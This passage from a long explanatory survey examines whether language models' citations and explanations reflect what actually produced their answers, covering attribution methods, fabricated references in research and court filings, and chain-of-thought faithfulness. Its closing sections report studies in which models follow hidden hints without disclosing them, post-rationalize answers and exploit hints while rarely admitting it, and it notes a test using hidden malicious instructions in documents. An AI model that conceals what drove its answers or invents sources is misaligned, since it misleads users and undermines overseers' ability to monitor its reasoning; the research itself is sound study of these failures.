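Depending on the model, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when the researchers covered the marked location but became wrong when they covered every copy. A test that covered only the marked location would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. When the fact appeared in only one place, covering it left 11–33% of answers correct. The samples are small. Every input in the table contained a copy by design, so the figures don't measure how often documents repeat a fact.

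Yuan and colleagues discuss EVICT, a system that covers the region a model cites and withholds the model's answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL had cited the marked location every time, such a system would have withheld 86% of the model's correct answers to the questions with copies.

One remedy is to look for all the copies of the fact and cover them. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search the other pages for it and check each match. Covering everything it found lowered the share of answers that survived to 32–38% in the three models they compared. This closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every copy they knew of. The search still missed nearly half of the pages with copies.

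If the museum's page and the tourist board's page both give Tuesday as the answer, even a perfect search can't reveal which one the model used. Covering either page alone leaves the answer unchanged, so by the removal test neither made a difference, yet covering both changes it. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes, each sufficient alone.

Researchers can deal with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They add the passages to an empty input in every possible order and average how much each one raises the score. The museum's page adds about 2.05 when it comes first and 0.03 when it comes second, so its share is 1.04, and the tourist board's page gets the same. The number of combinations doubles with each passage, from 32 for five passages to more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*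 (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that one step assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when a search has collected them for the same question.

Equal shares divide credit fairly, but the model may not have drawn equally on both pages, and may have read only one. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses the same mathematics to divide credit among the sources of an AI search engine, and gives more to the more relevant source when two overlap. It splits the answer into key points and has a language model score how well each source supports each point. The shares therefore measure support, and a source can earn one without having influenced the answer.

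### When the model already knows the answer

With a well-known fact such as the capital of Germany, the model's parametric memory acts as the second source, but researchers can't remove it from the input. The passage's score is therefore near zero whether the model copied "Berlin" from it or did not use it at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the unintuitive behaviours of their method, which can give a low score to a passage that clearly supports the statement.

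A model could be said to "use" a passage in two senses. In the first, it would have answered differently without the passage. In the second, information from the passage helped produce the answer, whether or not the answer would have been the same without it. A person who reads a familiar phone number off a card uses the card only in the second sense, because they would have dialled the same number anyway. The removal test detects only the first kind of use.

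Wallat and colleagues require that a faithful citation had a causal effect on the answer. This could mean that the answer would have been different without the cited passage, or only that the model used the passage to produce the answer. The first reading seems too strict, because no citation for a fact the model knows well could then be faithful, however closely the model read the page. The second is hard to test without looking inside the model.

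Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing facts that the model can't know. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses synthetic news articles in one dataset and replaces real names with fictional ones in another. A correct answer about an invented event must come from the input, unless the model guesses. A model could often guess correctly in the dataset with fictional names, because every answer is yes or no.

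Buchmann and Gurevych expected models to cite worse when the facts were already in their training data, since they would rely less on the documents. On one of the three datasets where they checked, models clearly cited better in these cases. On the other two, some models did better and others worse. But they measured only whether models cited the right documents, so a model that answers from memory and then finds a supporting document would score well.

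### Changing the fact instead

Editing a passage can reveal an influence that removing it would miss. When Abbas and colleagues planted false values in passages, Qwen2.5-7B usually repeated them, even for facts it could state without any passages. For those facts, removing the unedited passages would probably have changed its answers little, which would have suggested that the answers didn't depend on the passages.

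The model answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. Perhaps it treats a date one year out as a correction but one a century out as a mistake. The experiment tested a small model, mostly on dates, so it doesn't show how newer models handle other kinds of facts.

Editing a passage also creates a conflict with the model's memory that the original input did not have. If the passage is edited to give Bonn as the German capital, a model that had written "Berlin" from memory might write "Bonn" because it was instructed to answer from the passages. The test therefore shows whether a passage can control the answer, but is weaker evidence of where the original answer came from.

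Changing a fact in the cited passage can help show whether an error on the page would have ended up in the answer. To find out whether the system would have said the same thing if its search had failed, researchers can remove the passage instead. In either test, they have to change or remove every copy of the fact, or the model can take the original value from a copy they missed.

### Estimating influence without testing every passage

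Testing passages one at a time takes one extra run of the model for each passage, or for each sentence if researchers want that much detail. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, which needs far fewer runs. It removes a random half or so of the sentences, calculates the probability of the statement, and repeats this 32 times with different random selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

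log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w<sub>d</sub>v<sub>d</sub>

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, and *v* is 1 if a sentence stayed in the input and 0 if it was removed. The weight *w* estimates how much each sentence contributed, and *b* is a constant. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify two influential sentences out of 98.

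Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite finds the text that influenced an answer, not just text that supports it. They removed the sentences it ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, including ones based on similar wording or on the model's attention. They also hid malicious instructions in documents to change a model's answer, so they knew what had caused the change. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

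The formula adds up the effects of separate sentences, so it works badly when several contain the same fact. With two copies, removing one matters only in the half of the runs where the other is also missing, so each copy gets roughly half the weight it would get alone. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in their PDFs. When a fact had copies, ContextCite gave the marked block of text about a third of its usual score, and the block's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Together, the copies scored about as much as a single block normally would.

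*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a method that uses the model's internal calculations to choose citations. It first compares the model's predictions for each word of its answer with and without the passages. If the predictions barely change, the word gets no citation. Otherwise, MIRAGE finds the word the model would have predicted without the passages, calculates which parts of the input most affect the choice between the two words, and cites the passages that contain those parts.

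The comparison removes all the passages at once, so a second copy of a fact in another passage can't hide the answer's dependence on the passages. A fact that the model can state equally well without them will usually get no citation, and Wallat and colleagues recommend leaving answers from memory uncited.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgments for short answers in five languages. With some calibration, its citations matched those judgments 86.7% of the time, against 84.2% for a much larger model that judged support and relied on machine translation. But the people labelled whether each document supported the answer and couldn't see what the model had used. Their agreement with MIRAGE therefore shows that its citations are plausible but is little evidence that they are faithful.

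*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that makes the estimate with much less computation. A language model contains many attention heads, components that weight earlier words when predicting the next one. Some heads focus on the text that the answer draws on, and others on apparently unrelated words, so a plain average of their weights is unreliable. AT2 learns how much weight to give each head by removing random pieces of text from 2,000 training examples and checking which heads predict the effect on the answer.

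This training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but it happens only once. After that, AT2 can score the sources of a new answer in less than half the time of a single run. Its scores predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as methods that need 32 or more runs for each answer. Like ContextCite, AT2 passed a test of influence, but both measure influence by removing passages. If removing a passage made no difference because the model already knew the fact, even a perfect AT2 would score the passage as having no influence.

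### Training models to cite what they depend on

Chuang and colleagues turned the removal test into a reward for better citations. SelfCite adds a second measurement to the probability drop, which is how well the probability holds up when the cited text is all that remains in the input. When the two are added together, the probability with the full input cancels out:

reward = log p(statement | cited text only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited text)

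A model should be able to produce the statement from a good citation alone, but not from the rest of the input. In the museum example, where two pages contain the same fact, citing both earns log 0.8 − log 0.1, or about 2.1. Citing either page alone earns about 0, and citing an unrelated page about parking earns about −2.1. The reward is therefore highest for citing every copy, but one good source still earns more than an irrelevant one. For Berlin, every citation earns about 0, so the reward can't be used to train a model to choose the right page for a fact it can already produce without a source.

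In the simplest version of SelfCite, the model writes a statement, proposes ten sets of citations for it, and keeps the set with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also trained a model to prefer these sets to its original citations. They started with LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to cite, and tested it on questions about long documents. The F1 score combines how fully the citations support each statement with how many of those citations are relevant.

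| Method | Average citation F1 | Average length of a citation, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B, after SelfCite training | 77.9 | 106 |
| LongCite-8B, after training, best of ten | 79.1 | 95 |

The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model can learn to produce longer citations instead of better ones. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the losing citations until both sets were equally long. Without this step, F1 on one dataset was 60.5, lower than the 64.1 the model scored before training.

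GPT-4o judged the citations by whether the cited text supported the statement, so the gains are in citation correctness, even though the reward measured dependence. The two improved together, which is encouraging because it suggests that text that makes a statement more likely usually supports it. Choosing the best of ten citations also leaves the statement unchanged. It can move the citation to the text the statement depends on, but it can't make the statement depend more on that text.

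C2-Cite is designed to connect the citation marker directly to the document. In an ordinary model, the internal representation of "[1]" is the same whatever document 1 contains. Yu and colleagues replaced it with an average of the representations of the document's words. They trained one component to recognise when a citation should come next and another to choose the document whose content fits best. They also increased the model's attention to the markers it had already written. On a standard benchmark, citation quality rose by 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over the best earlier method.

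A separate model judged citation quality by checking whether the cited text supported the answer, so this result doesn't establish faithfulness either. The better answers are a hint that the model was drawing more on its documents. When Van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components that promote citing in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses containing the correct answer also rose, from 55% to 64% on harder questions. If citing and answering were entirely separate processes, strengthening one should not have helped the other. But neither study removed the passages to see whether the improved answers depended on them.

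### When a missing citation may be honest

Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark called CiteControl to measure citation errors separately from wrong answers. They gave 18 models about 20 documents per question and, for the main results, scored citations only when the answer was correct. Models with at least three billion parameters nearly always cited the right document when one was enough, but did worse when the answer required several. On the MuSiQue dataset, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49%.

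One of their examples is the question of when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document fails under CiteControl's rules, because a reader needs both to check the answer. But most models can name the capital without the first document. If the model did so from memory, citing only the second document accurately reflects what it used. Citing the first as well would help the reader, but that citation would be post-rationalization.

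Buchmann and Gurevych propose Citention, a method for producing citations that help readers verify answers. It scores each document by combining how likely the model was to cite it, how much attention the model gave it, and how well it matched in a conventional search, then cites the documents with the highest scores. Across six models, the combination improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% on average. Attention alone gave an average gain of at least 10% on two datasets with longer answers.

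Citention's attention scores include AT2's, which estimate influence, but its search scores use no information about how the model reached its answer. The search scores can therefore add a document that supports the statement but did not influence the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych's evaluation would count such a citation as a success, because they scored the results against lists of the right documents or with models that check whether a document supports the statement.

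Their attention scores improved when they ignored the reasoning text that some models write before answering. This is probably the same problem as with the 34-year-old. The model takes a fact from a document, writes it into its reasoning, and then answers from the reasoning, so the answer's direct link to the document is weak.

### Choosing the evidence first

Developers can also have the model choose its evidence before it writes. In a quote-first design, the model copies "Closed on Tuesdays" from the museum's page and then answers from the quotation. In what Buchmann and Gurevych call an attribution-first design, the model selects pieces of evidence and then writes statements tied to them. They left these designs out of their experiments because the designs need several calls to the model, which makes them slow and complicated.

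Selecting the text before writing the answer prevents the system from looking for passages that agree with a finished answer, as it can when it adds citations in a separate step. If the writing step receives only the selected text, no passage outside the selection can have supplied the statement directly. Researchers can also easily test this design by changing "Tuesdays" to "Thursdays" in the quotation, running the writing step again and checking whether the answer changes to match.

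But the model can still draw on its parametric memory at both steps. It can select the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and then write "Berlin" from memory, as it would have without the quotation. It may even select the sentence because its parametric memory already favors "Berlin", which would be post-rationalization even though the quotation comes before the answer.

Choosing passages before writing an answer does not guarantee that the answer depends on them. According to Wallat and colleagues, Command R+, the model in the first planting test, works in four steps. It predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations. Although it chose passages before it wrote anything, it still cited a page about Richard Nixon for the name of an actor in *Rocky*. It may have selected the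 page at the second step, if it was already going to answer "Carl Weathers", or at the fourth, when it could match the name on the page to its finished answer.

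## Where does a reference come from when nothing was looked up?

An ungrounded system writes its references from parametric memory. The same process sometimes produces an exact reference to a real work and sometimes a convincing reference to a work that doesn't exist.

### Writing a reference token by token

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. One of its answers was the 2020 paper that introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation". The model got the title and the first six authors right, but it dated the paper 2023 and placed it in a journal, with a volume and page numbers. The paper had appeared in conference proceedings.

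The model predicted this reference token by token, like any other text, and never compared the result with a catalogue. Thousands of bibliographies list the paper's authors in the same order, so after "Lewis, P., Perez, E.," the next name is easy to predict. The title is easy to predict for the same reason. For the page numbers, the model may have nothing to go on except that digits belong there.

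When a subject is obscure, no single continuation is much more likely than the rest. But the topic still makes certain surnames likely, those surnames make certain co-authors likely, and the field makes certain journals likely. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, examine one such fabricated reference, to a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health that does not exist. The listed first author had published on such interventions, and the listed co-authors had published with the first author. The volume number fitted the year, and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) began like others from that journal.

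Models can also blend famous works together. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", a paper that does not exist. Goodfellow's group wrote two much-cited papers with nearly identical titles, and other people wrote surveys of the subject.

### Which works a model remembers

Of the 100 references in Niimi's experiment, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. References to more frequently cited papers were more accurate. Niimi estimates that the model begins to recall a reference rather than piece it together at around 90 citations, and reproduces some references almost word for word from about 1,250. Having more than 1,250 citations doesn't guarantee an accurate reference, since the paper on retrieval-augmented generation had more than 12,000.

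The model recalled titles and first authors most easily, but it rarely got co-authors or journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Whether it got the year right was unrelated to how often a paper had been cited. Niimi suggests that the model guesses when a field was most active. A simpler possibility is that it copied the year from the prompt, which included a template with 2023 filled in. All four faulty references that Niimi analyses in detail are dated 2023.

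Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a general rule. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *S* stands in for how often the topic came up in training, which the researchers couldn't observe. The table shows what the formula predicts for the most and least studied topics.

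| Topic | Works on the topic | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 405 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Climate change | 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Preventing school dropout in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation, so other things matter too, such as how a developer trained the model. The pattern also fits the real papers that the models named. Those from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, while those from the 405-billion-parameter version had 806, so the larger model recalled less famous papers. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

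### How often models invent references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models from six developers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software compared the 69,557 references with three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%.

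| Model | References given | Hallucinated, strict threshold (80) | Hallucinated, looser threshold (65) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

OpenAI's small model improved greatly from one generation to the next, and Anthropic's got worse. Both changes are smaller under the looser threshold, which probably gives a more accurate rate of fabricated references. Of the references that failed the strict test, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a model with web search check 75 references from that range, 71 were real. Most of the "hallucinated" references were therefore garbled versions of real ones. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as its predecessor, so part of its improvement may come from leaving out doubtful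 ones. The prompt's instructions conflicted on this point, since they called for at least eight papers but only ones the model was confident existed.

Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics. Across all models, the rates were 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classics. Oddly, both are well above the 42% for all references together, and Naser doesn't explain why. The 42% may include easier cases from another part of the study, where models picked papers from a list in the prompt. If so, the rates in the table are too low for references written purely from memory.

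Naser also found no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that told the models not to cite anything. This shows only that the models followed the instruction, so it does not establish Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when asked for them.

Naser left out the largest models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included several, the newest from May 2026, in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The test was hard because 50 of the missing references were fabrications that had appeared in print, and a suitable paper may not always exist.

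| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those papers | Every detail right, among all responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

The models went wrong mainly on author names, typically giving the right first author and making up the rest. Even a reference with every detail right might not support the passage, and Topaz and colleagues did not check whether it did.

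Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. Declining is the better response when a model has nothing to recall, but Opus 4.8 evidently could not always detect when that was the case.

### Asking again

If a model recalls a real reference because it appeared many times in the training data, the model should give the same one when asked again, and other models should give it too. An invented reference depends more on chance. Naser found that only 16.5% of titles given by a single model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% by three or more. Repeating the prompt distinguished real references from invented ones almost as well. Of the references that a model gave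 in just one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, versus 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

Agreement between models is a useful filter, though it discards real but obscure works, which researchers often most need help finding. If the figures include the task with the supplied lists, they also exaggerate how well agreement works, because models choosing from the same list of real papers would naturally agree. Some fabricated titles also recur. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT, prompted again, gave the same fabricated titles with different years. Looking the work up in a database is cheaper than asking three models and gives a more direct answer.

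### Fabricated references in print

Many authors evidently don't look up the papers they cite. In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he didn't recognise. Naddaf and Quill report that the title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the error to a language model's suggestion, and the journal corrected it.

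Topaz's group also reported an audit of the biomedical literature in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one co-author works, the group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

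A second audit produced a far larger estimate. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* letter covers. Some references have always failed to match any known title because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the rise since then to language models. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, including about 8,140 in PubMed Central in August alone. The August figure is twice what the *Lancet* audit found there in three years.

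The *Lancet* audit counted individual fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that it excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed, so its total is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the excess of unmatched references. They can't identify which references make up that excess, so their figure would include unmatched titles from any other new source. They do show that the rise is steeper in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that peer review catches few of these references, with 85.3% still there after publication.

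Software can also make errors when it reads references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led nowhere. When software extracts text from a PDF, a lost space can break a genuine identifier and make it look invented. *Nature*'s reporters therefore checked by hand the 100 publications that software had ranked most suspicious among some 4,000 from 2025. Naddaf and Quill report that 65 of the 100 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist.

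AI researchers' own conference papers have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with a hallucinated reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that about one in 20 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences contained at least two hallucinated references. They counted only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong authors.

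### Fabricated references in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin and cited in Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The database held 2,184 decisions on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a smaller British list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month.

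These are cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so they are weak evidence of how often lawyers file invented references. Charlotin describes the entries in *AI Hallucination Cases* as typically fake citations, but also counts other AI-generated arguments.

Most, but not all, of the people involved were representing themselves. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Even when an AI answer appears during a search, the system evidently may not have looked up the reference.

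### Can a remembered reference be faithful?

Suppose an ungrounded system writes that people often can't say what influenced their choices, and cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article, which exists and supports the claim. Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, the citation can't be faithful because the system did not retrieve the article. But they wrote that definition for retrieval-grounded systems. A model that retrieves nothing still has to learn its facts from somewhere, and if it learned this one from the article, the citation would name the true origin.

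The model may not have learned the finding from the article. The article may never have been in the training data, since a model can pick up the authors, title and year from other people's bibliographies. Or it may have been there, but the model learned the finding from textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts that describe the stocking study. Niimi's results make both more plausible. If a model recalls a reference more accurately the more often other works cite it, then an accurate reference is much stronger evidence that the model saw the reference many times than that it ever saw the work.

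The works that a model can cite accurately are mostly famous ones, and their findings appear in so many other places that removing the original from the training data might not change what the model says. A claim found in only one obscure paper would depend on that paper, but the model is likely to get the reference wrong. Faithful citation from memory is therefore possible in principle, but it is hardest for obscure papers, where it would be most informative.

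### Tying claims to training documents

The direct test would be to train the model again without the article and see whether it still makes the claim. Retraining a large model for each citation is far too expensive, so researchers have tried other approaches.

One approach is to train a model to name its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each training document so that the model learned the two together. They then trained it to answer questions and give the identifier of the document that contained the answer. The model learned to do this for biographies of invented people, provided the researchers also varied the text of the documents during training.

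Because the people were invented, the model could have learned about them only from those documents, so a right answer with the right identifier did show where the model had learned it. But when a thousand documents in ordinary training data contain the same fact, the model may learn to name one that supports the claim, even if that document mattered no more than the others. The identifier is also text that the model predicts, so it can be wrong in the same way as a page number.

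OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, starts with a finished answer. Within seconds, it finds long stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. The institute can do this for its OLMo models because, unlike most developers, it publishes their training data, which runs to trillions of words and word pieces.

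For the claim about choices, such a search could show whether the same wording appears in the training data, and whether it comes from the article itself or a textbook. It can't show that the model learned the claim there. A match may be a common phrase, and the real source may express the idea in different words, which a search for exact matches would miss. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

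Influence functions address causes more directly by estimating how a model's output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training, without retraining the model. When Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to large language models in 2023, they found that influence was typically spread over many documents. If that holds for the claim about choices, no single reference could be its origin. The estimates rely on approximations that are hard to check in models this large.

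### The invented source and the misused one

Fabricated references are a serious failure but easy to catch. Software from Russinovich and colleagues checked the references at one conference for about four cents a paper. But no check of this kind will catch a real source that doesn't say what the text claims.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the opposing side pointed out that a brief contained invented quotations from court decisions. The lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the decisions in place. Someone would have to read the decisions to find that error.

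Retrieval makes the first failure less common, but the second can still easily occur. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents. Careful reading can expose a misused source, but not post-rationalization.

Topaz and colleagues recommend connecting models to a database of complete, genuine references, since models already name a real paper in more than four out of ten responses. That would prevent many invented co-authors and broken identifiers. But if the model has already written a claim from memory, the database only supplies a real paper to attach to it.

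## Do a model's explanations describe what produced its answer?

Besides citing sources, models can explain an answer, either by writing out their reasoning or by replying when a user asks how they got it. Such an explanation may be a sound argument for the answer without describing how the model reached it.

### Before the answer or after it

Researchers call the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, gives the formula

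p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

where *x* is the question, *t* the reasoning and *y* the answer. The last term contains *t*, so different reasoning can lead to a different answer. If the model answers first and then gives an explanation *e*, the formula becomes

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The answer no longer depends on the explanation, which came too late to affect it.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses both orders of answer and explanation. In one version, a model receives an image and a question about it, then picks an answer. It then receives a second message, "Explain why you answered with", followed by its own answer. In the other, the model writes its explanation before it picks.

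An explanation given after an answer can still be accurate, just as a driver can correctly say afterwards why she braked. The model still has the question in its input and the same parameters, so it may draw on some of the information it used to answer. Reasoning written before an answer, however, may have no effect on it. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did so in 2023 by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

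Sometimes a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning alone that a step is missing. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct length of 13 to work out the perimeter. The 13 must have come from a step the model didn't write down.

### Hidden hints

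In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose that position for the new question too, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern, just as the shoppers in the stocking study never named position as a reason. When the pattern led the models to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

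Anthropic extended the method in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't fully explain the omissions. In a related experiment, models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

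These rates cover only answers that a hint had changed, so they don't mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. A model can leave out a hint and still correctly describe other things its answer depended on. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall share also varied by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three methods Young used to classify the same cases.

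A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

### Hints that take work to use

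The most recent repeat, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 60 science questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time. The hints were either simple, with a wrong option given in a tag beside the question, or complex, with a calculation whose result pointed to a wrong option.

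Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the difference was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but almost always mentioned them.

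The experiment builds on a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, who distinguished two roles for a chain of thought. If the model already has an answer, the reasoning can be a justification written afterwards, and it need not include the real cause. But if the model can't work out the answer in a single pass through the network, it has to write down the steps, so it is hard for the model to use a complex hint without the reasoning showing it.

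The results fit this account but don't fully establish it. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't solve them silently or because they were less likely to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. The models also usually mentioned hints that they could have solved without writing anything. Across five kinds of complex hint, every model followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Since nothing seems to have forced the models to mention these hints, Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could stop them from doing so.

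They also tested versions of one model, OLMo-3, from successive stages of its training. After an early stage in which the model learned from example responses, it would often derive the correct answer, note that the hint disagreed, and write that it was going with the hint. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it tended to post-rationalize, constructing an argument that ended at the hinted answer and presenting this as its own insight. The finding comes from one family of models, and partly from reading transcripts by hand.

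### Influences that arrive through a tool

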